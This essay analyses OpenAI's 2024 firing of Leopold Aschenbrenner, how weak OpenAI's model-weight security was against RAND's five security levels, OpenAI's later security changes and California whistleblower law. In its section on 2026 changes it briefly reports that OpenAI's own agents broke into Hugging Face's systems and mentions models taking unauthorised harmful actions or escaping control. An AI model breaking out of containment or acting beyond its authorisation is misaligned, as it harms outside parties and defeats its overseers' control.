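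When the New York Times reported on the messaging breach in July, OpenAI used much the same wording. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) quotes the reply more fully than most other outlets. Liz Bourgeois, the spokeswoman, said that the company was grateful for the concerns he had raised as an employee but that they had not led to his "separation". She repeated the June sentence about his later claims and said these included "his characterisations of our security, notably this incident", meaning the breach that OpenAI says it dealt with before he joined.

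These statements deny one cause of the firing without giving another. The explanation that Aschenbrenner had leaked information became public through an anonymous source, and he says the company gave its staff the same explanation. In its replies to reporters, OpenAI did not describe the brainstorming document, defend the lawyer's questions or say whether anyone had told him that the HR warning was the deciding factor.

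Companies often say little about why they fired someone, because of privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI was no more open in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a "significant breach of trust" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Its silence about the details of Aschenbrenner's case is therefore weak evidence that his account of them is right. thezvi gave the silence more weight. He wrote more than a week after the interview that he had seen no denial, but he seems to have missed or discounted the statement to Business Insider.

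### Whether both accounts can be true

The two sides may contradict each other less than they seem to, because a decision can have several reasons that were each necessary, just as a fire needs both fuel and a spark. Lawyers call each of these a but-for reason. A useful way to identify them is to ask whether OpenAI would have kept Aschenbrenner if a given fact had been different.

Suppose OpenAI followed a common disciplinary rule under which a first offence brings a warning and a second brings dismissal. Suppose also that it counted only two offences, the memo and then the brainstorming document.

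| Change in the facts | What OpenAI does under this rule |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner never shares the brainstorming document | It keeps him, since there is no second offence |
| He receives no HR warning | It warns him about the document and keeps him |
| He shows the memo to managers but not to directors | It warns him about the document and keeps him |
| He sends directors a memo on some harmless subject | It fires him if it objects to employees writing to directors, but keeps him if it objected to what he wrote about security |

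Under this rule, the leak and the HR warning were both necessary for the firing. OpenAI can therefore truthfully tell its staff that it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, and the person who dismissed him can truthfully say that the leak would not have led to a firing without the earlier warning.

OpenAI's public denial can also be true if the company punished him for going to the directors rather than for what he told them. He says leaders responded favorably to the memo before it reached the board, which is some evidence for this.

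But reconciling the two sides this way requires reading OpenAI's words very narrowly. In June the spokesperson specifically included the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised with the board, which most people would understand as a denial that going to the board had anything to do with the firing. If the company meant that it welcomed his concerns but punished him for taking them to directors, and that this punishment later led to his firing, its statement was misleading even if it was literally defensible.

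The HR employee's alleged remark that fear of Chinese espionage was racist also suggests that OpenAI objected to more than Aschenbrenner's writing to directors. The lawyer's question about how much security AGI would need suggests the same, if Aschenbrenner remembers it correctly, because the lawyer didn't need his opinion on that to enforce a rule about who may write to directors.

OpenAI may have decided that sharing the document was enough by itself to justify dismissal. The company also fired Izmailov for alleged leaking, and no published account connects him with a security memo. If he had done something comparable and had no earlier warning, then OpenAI was willing to fire people for a first leak, and it would probably have fired Aschenbrenner even without the HR warning. But nobody outside the company knows whether Izmailov had been warned before, or whether what he allegedly leaked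 was far more serious.

Aschenbrenner could be mistaken about why he was fired even if he is reporting the conversation accurately. The person who dismissed him may not have made the decision, or may have mentioned the HR warning to make the firing sound orderly. A statement like "we would only have warned you, but you already have a warning" is a procedural justification, and more senior people may have decided to fire him earlier and for other reasons.

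Alternatively, OpenAI's leaders may have wanted Aschenbrenner gone because they resented the memo, and used the document as an excuse, in which case the company's denial is false. thezvi reads the story roughly this way, if Aschenbrenner's statements are true and complete. He adds that if this document was the worst thing OpenAI could find after searching everything, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than he would expect of a typical AI company employee. That is a fair point about the reasons Aschenbrenner has disclosed, but it assumes that OpenAI told him everything it had found, which employers don't have to do.

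According to the Times report in The Star, Aschenbrenner argued that his dismissal was politically motivated. He had refused to sign the letter supporting Altman's return. He says he had also pressed the leaders to keep their public commitments, and had asked whether building the core infrastructure for AGI with authoritarian governments was consistent with the company's mission and the national interest. If the leaders wanted to remove an ally of Sutskever who often argued with them, they might have fired him even if he had never written the memo. OpenAI would then be right that his security concerns did not lead to the firing, but the leak would not be the true reason either.

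The but-for test has a known weakness when several reasons were each sufficient. If OpenAI's leaders had three such grounds for the firing, removing any one would have changed nothing, so none of them passes the test, yet it would be strange to say that none mattered. Aschenbrenner says that the memo was a major reason and also that OpenAI told him he would not have been fired without it, but he does not separate the two claims. The second is stronger. If there were several sufficient reasons, the memo could have been a major one even though he would have been fired without it.

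Of these possibilities, a rule that a second offence leads to dismissal best fits what is known. It explains why OpenAI fired him over a minor leak, and why it would mention the memo when firing him but later deny that his concerns were the cause. It also doesn't require anyone to have made up a conversation. It doesn't explain the question about loyalty, which suggests that some people at the company had other reasons for wanting him gone. The published accounts aren't enough to determine how much those reasons mattered.

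### How far to trust each side

Aschenbrenner had reasons to present his firing as punishment for a warning. When the interview came out, he was launching an investment firm with money from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison. Goldman reports that the speed of the launch made some former colleagues suspect he had prepared it while still at OpenAI. A reputation for leaking would have hurt him with investors, and being seen as right about security would have helped both the firm and the essays he was publishing that day.

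Yet he told the story less favourably to himself than he could have. He volunteered that the leak was the main accusation. He said OpenAI had no obligation to keep him and could reasonably have told him that it no longer trusted him to toe the line and parted ways. Patel suggested that OpenAI had treated the board as outsiders and counted the memo as part of the leak, which would have made the company look much worse. Aschenbrenner corrected him, which someone inventing a grievance would be unlikely to do, and said the leak allegation was only about the document he had shared for feedback.

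Aschenbrenner also gave the number of recipients, the line OpenAI objected to and the words of the person who fired him, and the company could have contradicted any of these. He could speak freely because he had turned down equity that came with a non-disclosure agreement. But specific details can still be wrong, and he alone decided what to leave out.

His promotion a few months before the firing is limited evidence in his favour. He says Sutskever endorsed it by writing something like "Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him." This makes it unlikely that OpenAI was dissatisfied with his research, but it has no bearing on whether he shared a document he should not have. Sutskever was also the head of his team and reportedly his ally, so the promotion would be stronger evidence if someone who had opposed Sutskever in November had also approved it.

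His refusal to sign the employees' letter may have led Altman's supporters to resent him. He says that the two most senior people who did not sign were Leike and "Andrej", apparently the researcher Andrej Karpathy, and that both had since left. Transformer also noted that many of those who did not sign had gone. These departures are weak evidence that OpenAI was pushing such people out. Leike resigned, and because 745 of about 770 employees signed, the remaining group of about 25 would have included an unusual number of people who were already unhappy with the company. Still, the lawyer's interest in what Aschenbrenner did in November suggests that the episode still mattered to the company.

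The colleagues who spoke to Goldman were divided about him, and some remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant. Their descriptions fit either side's explanation, since they make it easy to believe both that managers wanted him gone for being difficult and that he wrote to directors without thinking about how his managers would take it. None of these colleagues claims to know how OpenAI reached its decision.

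Several researchers made a more serious allegation to Goldman. They said that at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner had casually told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs OpenAI had. Companies train AI models on these chips, and rivals can use the number to gauge what a company can build. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Wang and Aschenbrenner denied it through spokespeople, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false".

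Two anonymous witnesses who say they heard something directly are better evidence than a rumour. They may have misheard, or mistaken an estimate based on public information for an inside figure. Aschenbrenner's representative suggests something close to the latter. If the witnesses are right, he gave away the kind of fact that he says he removed from the brainstorming document, which makes his claim to be careful with secrets less credible. But Goldman states that this incident was unrelated to his firing, so it doesn't help explain OpenAI's decision.

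OpenAI had at least as strong a motive to shape the story. By June 2024 it had lost both leaders of its safety team, and admitting that it had punished an employee for warning directors would have damaged its reputation and perhaps its position in court. In May, Altman had to admit that the company's exit documents contained a provision for taking back departing employees' equity, which he said should never have been there. Fortune (2024) quotes him as writing, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." If the chief executive didn't know what was in the exit documents, a spokeswoman may not have known everything that happened in a dismissal meeting, and her denial could have been wrong even if she made it in good faith.

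Later reporting has supported another of Aschenbrenner's complaints, that OpenAI broke its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, says the team received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%. Aschenbrenner was therefore right about something OpenAI had reason to play down, which makes his account of the firing somewhat more credible, though far fewer people witnessed his dismissal than knew about the shortfall.

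The same investigation raises doubts about Altman's honesty. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), it drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which the New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded competing companies, so they are not neutral either. It isn't publicly known whether Altman took part in the decision to fire Aschenbrenner. The memos are a reason not to accept OpenAI's account merely because it is official, but they are not evidence about this dismissal.

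Someone at OpenAI probably told Aschenbrenner that the HR warning was the deciding factor in his firing. The remark is the sort of thing an HR department says, he repeated it consistently when Patel misunderstood him, and OpenAI has not specifically denied it. The claim that the company set out to punish him for his opinion of its security has much less support, because it depends on what its leaders were thinking. The investigation file or testimony from the people who made the decision might show this.

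| Claim | Who makes it | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told staff that it fired him for leaking | Aschenbrenner; an anonymous source also gave leaking as the reason | Well supported; the two sides agree on this |
| He leaked to journalists | Some press reports | Poorly supported; he says the recipients were three researchers |
| The brainstorming document contained nothing confidential | Aschenbrenner | Uncertain; the four-year goal was public, but the full line may have revealed more |
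| Sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI | Aschenbrenner, citing former colleagues | Plausible, but he chose whom to ask and they heard only his version |
| He was unforthcoming in the investigation | OpenAI, by his account | Weak as described; he admits he forgot the names at first |
| He discussed policy with outsiders in ways the company disliked | OpenAI, by his account | He admits the conversations and denies that they broke any norm |
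| A lawyer asked about his team's loyalty and the November crisis | Aschenbrenner | His word alone; OpenAI has not addressed it in its published replies |
| OpenAI told him the HR warning turned a second warning into a firing | Aschenbrenner | More likely than not; no second witness, and only a general denial |
| The security concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal | OpenAI | Possibly true of what he wrote; doubtful if it includes his going to the board |
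| The leak was an excuse to remove him | Some commentators, if his account is complete | Possible but unproven; OpenAI was already worried about leaks |
| He told Alexandr Wang how many GPUs OpenAI had | Several anonymous researchers, two of whom say they heard it | Disputed; both men deny it, and it was not related to the firing |

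## Whether OpenAI's security was as weak as he said

The accuracy of the security memo doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had good reason to fire Aschenbrenner or treated him fairly. He says the memo called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors. "Insufficient" is a claim about what a thief could do, and "egregiously" adds that OpenAI had fallen far short of what a responsible company would have done. Testing either claim requires a standard that neither he nor OpenAI created.

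### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, the year after Aschenbrenner wrote the memo, Nevo and colleagues at RAND built a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and listed what a company would need to keep each group from stealing its weights. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also meets the requirements for levels 1 to 3.

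| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity besides the password; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; guarded data centres |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of defence |
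| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for weights; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

State theft can fall under level 4 or level 5, depending on how badly a government wants the weights. The top states can run level 4 operations more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the handful they care about most. Nevo and colleagues wrote that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

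Their experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for level 3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A verdict that a company failed level 3 is therefore easier to defend than a precise claim about how far it was from level 5.

The scale covers only weights. One of the level 4 measures, the limit on outgoing data, works because a leading model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs nearly twelve days to copy a single terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. The limits can't protect methods. In a 2026 report, researchers at RAND identified 44 ways of stealing methods and proposed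 five matching security levels.

### What hundreds of engineers could have taken

The best evidence for the memo comes from William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its technical staff. In the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 17 September, he said that OpenAI's systems had contained vulnerabilities for "long periods of time". He said that he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have used them to bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He added that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but had not prioritized it internally.

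Saunders was talking about employees, who already had accounts on OpenAI's systems, not about foreign hackers. He gave no dates, but at least one of these periods can't have ended long before Aschenbrenner arrived, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Saunders didn't describe the vulnerabilities, explain how he knew that hundreds of people could have used them, or allege that anyone had stolen anything.

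He is also not entirely independent. He writes of the Superalignment team as "we", so he was apparently a colleague of Aschenbrenner's, and he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. However, he made the claim under his own name in a statement to Congress, where deliberate lying is a crime, and many current employees could have contradicted it.

If he was right, OpenAI was below level 3 during those periods, and therefore also below levels 4 and 5, because a company at level 3 should be able to stop its own staff. A foreign government could have exploited this without defeating OpenAI's outer defences, by bribing or threatening an engineer, getting its own candidate hired, or taking over an engineer's account from abroad. Nevo and colleagues note that measures against disloyal employees also reduce the danger from outsiders who pose as employees.

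The risk of theft depends heavily on the number of engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service has an independent 0.5% chance of recruiting or hacking each engineer. Its chance of getting at least one of n engineers is then 1 − 0.995^n, which is about 10% for 20 engineers and about 78% for 300. This helps explain why some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

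Saunders did not allege any theft, but that is weak evidence that none occurred. According to Nevo and colleagues, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company with weak monitoring would be even less likely to discover an intrusion.

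The messaging breach also supports Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets. The intruder, whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual, reached a forum where employees discussed their technology. An intelligence service that wanted the same messages could probably have got in too.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, gave the company's side to the New York Times more than two months before Saunders testified. "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT," he said in the report, which The Star reprinted. He called the work "a journey" to understand the risks, stay ahead of them and deepen OpenAI's resilience.

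Knight may well be right about the investment, and if so, it is unfair to suggest that OpenAI ignored security until someone complained. But a company can spend money on security for years and still leave a gap that hundreds of its engineers could use. Aschenbrenner's complaint was about how well the security worked, and Knight did not say which attackers OpenAI could stop.

Saunders blamed the company's priorities. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, an account of the hearing, quotes him as saying that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity" and that it was therefore "reluctant to do things that might slow down researchers". Aschenbrenner described the same trade-off in his essay. Every company makes it to some extent, because always putting security ahead of research would soon leave nothing worth protecting.

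Aschenbrenner was almost certainly right that OpenAI's security was insufficient against a determined state. If no company could reach level 5 in 2024, OpenAI could not have reached it in 2023. But his claim would also have been true of a company with excellent security.

The word "egregiously" is justified only if OpenAI had also neglected precautions it could have taken. It could have stopped ordinary engineers from bypassing access controls, since that did not depend on the new technology level 5 would need. Saunders's testimony therefore also supports "egregiously", at least for weights. Without it, the main support for the word would be Aschenbrenner's opinion.

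### Whether rival companies did better

None of this shows that OpenAI's security was worse than its competitors'. Saunders told the senators that the incentives to put rapid development first "apply to the entire industry". Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay criticised all the leading American AI companies, including Google DeepMind. His memo, as far as he has described it, did not compare OpenAI with other companies.

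OpenAI disclosed less than at least one rival about what it was defending against. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety, reviewed OpenAI's 2025 safety rules in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to discuss which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, and credited the idea to Anthropic's policy. According to the review, OpenAI had also declined in the past to share information about security incidents. Such secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to trust a company's defences, but it doesn't show that they are weaker, and a company that publishes an excellent plan may still fail to follow it.

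A fair comparison would require the same skilled attackers to test several companies and report what they could take. Companies have a decent reason not to publish detailed results, because they could help thieves.

Comparing OpenAI with other AI companies matters more for judging its managers than for judging the memo. If every AI company was below level 3, the managers could say they met industry standards, and Aschenbrenner could answer that the whole industry was exposed. Being slightly safer than a rival deters a thief who wants one easy target, but it helps much less against a government that can attack all the companies at once.

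### What OpenAI changed from 2024 to 2026

By July 2024 OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee to explore how it should handle the risks of future technologies. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks. OpenAI also made him a director, which gave the board a member with rare knowledge of state hacking.

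OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, and that the board can reverse a decision. The committee does not fix gaps in access controls itself, but it can ask managers to explain those gaps. By 2025, directors had a formal right to demand from managers the kind of information Aschenbrenner had sent them on his own initiative.

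The framework, which OpenAI updated in April 2025, sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for in its models and what protection each requires. Once a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI research, OpenAI commits to a list of security controls. Under these controls, employees get access only to what their jobs require, and OpenAI logs and reviews that access. Changes to critical infrastructure need several people's approval. Staff watch for intrusions around the clock, internal teams or hired specialists test the defences by attacking them, and outside auditors check the controls.

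Most of these measures belong to levels 1 to 3 on RAND's scale. The list does not include the hardware limits on outgoing data that Nevo and colleagues placed at level 4. OpenAI writes that its practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that could cover anyone from an amateur to an intelligence service. AI Lab Watch called the security section disappointing and asked for transparent outside audits, or at least for statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. It also asked for a plan that would let OpenAI reach level 5 if it needed to.

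OpenAI later described its protections in more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI says that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and that its access controls include approval by more than one person. It also says that it screens employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. If OpenAI applies these controls as described, an engineer acting alone should find it much harder to do what Saunders said hundreds could once have done.

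OpenAI also says outsiders test and audit its security, but it gives no results. The audits it names, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, check whether a company has sensible controls and follows them. A company can pass both without anyone having tried to attack it as a hostile intelligence service would.

In July 2025, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported the changes that most resemble Aschenbrenner's proposals. According to McKay's summary of the report in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, OpenAI used a practice called "information tenting" to sharply limit which employees could see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces. It also controlled entry to its offices with fingerprint scanners and kept proprietary technology on offline computers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI was vetting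 staff more thoroughly. Aschenbrenner had proposed restricted access, vetting and offline computers in his essay a year earlier.

In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security again, this time around Astra, a model it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and a pause on Astra work that did not yet meet them. The pause does not mean that this work had broken the old requirements.

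At this point, OpenAI was more worried about other dangers than about theft. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said the company had to guard against malicious users employing Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI restructured its research systems after its own agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. That was a failure to contain models rather than a theft from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it has cut entire computing clusters off from the internet. OpenAI did this to contain its models, but it also makes it harder for an intruder to send weights out, which is why Aschenbrenner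 had asked for data centres with no outside network connection. Isolation does less against a disloyal employee, and it can't cover every copy of the weights, because OpenAI's customers reach its released models online.

### Whether the later changes prove him right

OpenAI says it tightens security as its models become more capable. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model triggers stricter controls when it reaches a set level of ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company described its latest measures as part of a broader tightening prompted by more capable models. On this view, the precautions around Astra don't show that OpenAI should have guarded GPT-4 just as closely.

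This is a reasonable defence of how OpenAI treated its weights, and Aschenbrenner himself thought the theft of GPT-4 would matter little. It is a weaker defence of how the company treated its methods, which stay useful for later models. It also does not excuse the vulnerabilities Saunders described. A company that sets up access controls has decided that its models are worth protecting, and the controls fail by that standard if hundreds of employees can get around them.

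OpenAI had other reasons to strengthen its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, another summary of the Financial Times report, dates the effort to 2024 and says it sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. An ordinary customer can collect such answers through the public service, so fingerprint scanners and offline computers would not have prevented it. Still, the accusation may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that Chinese competitors wanted its technology badly enough to copy it. By then the company was publicly expressing a fear similar to the one that, by Aschenbrenner's account, an HR employee had called racist.

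The improvements that began in 2024 may have been a response to his memo or to the criticism that followed his dismissal, or Knight's department may have already planned them. OpenAI has not credited him with any of them. The resemblance between his proposals and its later measures is weak evidence that he influenced them, because security experts had been recommending limited access and staff vetting long before he did. It is better evidence that his cheaper proposals were practical. OpenAI adopted several of them and continued to release leading models, so they can't have slowed its research disastrously.

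Whether he was right about the need to start early is less clear. With Astra, OpenAI faced something like the choice he had predicted, between continuing development and waiting until its defences were ready. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified the controls a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt development until it did. When Astra approached that level sixteen months later, the company had to pause work while it strengthened its protections.

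But the delay over Astra lasted weeks, whereas Aschenbrenner expected defences against a determined state to take years. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release by 1 September. Those safeguards were mainly against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, and OpenAI did not claim that they would keep a government from stealing the model's weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which proposes defences that might prevent such theft, is only a first revision. His forecast is therefore still plausible.

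## What protected an employee who gave such a warning

An American employer can usually dismiss someone for giving correct advice, so even if Aschenbrenner was right about OpenAI's security, his job was protected only if a law covered his warning. Whether he could talk about it afterwards depended on the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the month after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, the news site Vox revealed what the company's exit papers contained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, had refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from criticizing the company. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Kokotajlo says the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*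 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million. Vested equity is pay an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take away his pay rather than offering him extra money for his silence.

OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. thezvi objected that it had told former employees only that it did not "intend to enforce" the promises they had already signed. That is weaker than cancelling them, because the company could change its mind, and anyone deciding whether to criticise it has to take that into account.

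Unlike Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner had no vested shares, because he had not reached his vesting cliff. He told Patel that OpenAI still offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" and that he turned it down because he didn't want to sign. He called it "pretty rough" to make vested equity depend on silence, but added that a severance agreement might be different. By that distinction, OpenAI treated him better than it treated Kokotajlo, because it offered him something it did not owe.

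thezvi suspected that OpenAI had fired him before the cliff in order to gain this leverage. That is possible, but anyone a company fires in the first year is normally short of the cliff, so the date alone is weak evidence.

Patel asked whether someone who had signed could have given the same interview, and Aschenbrenner said, "Quite possibly not." His account is public partly because he was willing to give up the money. Other people may have had similar stories and taken the equity, so the lack of complaints from former employees before May 2024 is poor evidence that OpenAI had treated them well.

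In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with employees. They alleged that the company required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the commission pays informants. The commission's rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report a possible breach of securities law. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

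Even if the complaint was justified, it would have done little to help Aschenbrenner. The commission's rules protect reports about breaches of securities law. A memo about weak defences would qualify only if OpenAI had misled investors about them, which he has not alleged.

### The "right to warn" letter and OpenAI's own policy

On 4 June 2024, the day Patel published the interview, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind released an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In the text that thezvi reproduces, they asked AI companies to do four things:

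- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening the vested pay of critics
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let employees raise concerns with any of these or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

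The last demand was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit, and that releasing an AI company's confidential information could itself be dangerous. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material. The signatories had partly addressed this concern by agreeing that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. thezvi also thought the signatories were asking for a lot, and suggested that in a true emergency an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences.

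Achiam's argument is especially strong for security, since a list of weaknesses in a company's security would help a thief. But it is a reason to keep such a warning inside the company, and Aschenbrenner sent his memo to colleagues, managers and directors. The letter's demand for a way to reach the board would have covered him without a right to publish secrets.

OpenAI introduced its own protections too late to help Aschenbrenner. In March 2024, when it announced the results of the outside investigation into Altman's removal, it said it would create an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. Aschenbrenner had written to the directors before either announcement, and any policy OpenAI had then is not known to be public.

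OpenAI made a broader claim in October 2026, when it defended its dismissal of three safety researchers. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote, in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Because "have not" also covers 2024, the statement contradicts what Aschenbrenner says he was told when OpenAI fired him, unless sending a memo to directors doesn't count as raising a concern.

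### The law in April 2024

Employment in California is normally "at will", which means either side can end it at any time and for almost any reason, unless their contract says otherwise. OpenAI therefore did not have to prove that the brainstorming document was confidential or that sharing it deserved dismissal. But an employer cannot legally fire someone because of their race, for example, or in retaliation for certain kinds of report.

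The main exception for whistleblowers is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. Under the text published by FindLaw, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a law or regulation. He must also give it to a government agency, to someone with authority over him, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the problem. He is protected even if he is wrong about the law, as long as his belief was reasonable. An employer who retaliates faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. Employers may still act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

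This section is a poor fit for a warning about security that is weak but lawful. In 2023 no general US law told an AI company how well to guard its own weights or methods against foreign spies, so OpenAI could have left them almost unprotected without breaking the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that New York also protects employees who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, but California had no such protection at the time.

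Aschenbrenner's lawyer could have looked for a breach of some other law, such as consumer protection law, which OpenAI might have violated if it had misled customers about its security. But by Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote in the memo that the company's security was insufficient, not that it was unlawful. If the memo did allege a particular breach, the answer would change.

If he had got past this obstacle, the rest of his case would have been much easier. According to LawAI, California shifts the burden of proof in retaliation suits. The employee has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

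If a court believed Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him when it fired him, the memo would easily have counted as a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone, perhaps by showing that it had fired Izmailov for a similar first offence. Uncertainty about which reasons were decisive would therefore have hurt OpenAI more than Aschenbrenner.

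### What California changed in 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 calculations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company LawAI could publicly identify as meeting both thresholds.

Under SB 53, employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes among these incidents the theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property, and loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone.

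Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this group of employees quite narrow. LawAI thinks the group probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but says courts may have to decide. Someone in Aschenbrenner's old job would have a good claim to be included.

It would be harder for him to show the right kind of danger. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident a model must also do one of three things:

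- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risks from how a company stores a model, so an employee could report that terrorists might steal the weights and use the model to make a biological weapon. But Aschenbrenner was mainly afraid that China would wipe out the American lead, which is not among the harms the definition lists. LawAI reads the definition as also excluding cyberattacks under human direction, such as those Chinese officers might direct using a stolen model. Stolen methods fit the definition even less well, since the thief would use them to train his own model.

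SB 53 offers a more promising route to protection because it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Since breaking the framework is now illegal, any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a violation can report it under section 1102.5, including those outside the safety teams.

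California law would protect an engineer who told his manager in 2026 that hundreds of colleagues could bypass the access controls promised in OpenAI's framework and copy an unreleased model. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security. A company that truthfully describes modest defences can comply with the law, and an employee who thinks those defences could never stop a foreign government would have no violation to report. The description the law requires also covers weights but not algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner considered the more urgent problem.

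Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must show the reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning like Aschenbrenner's could now reach the directors without the employee having to write to them.

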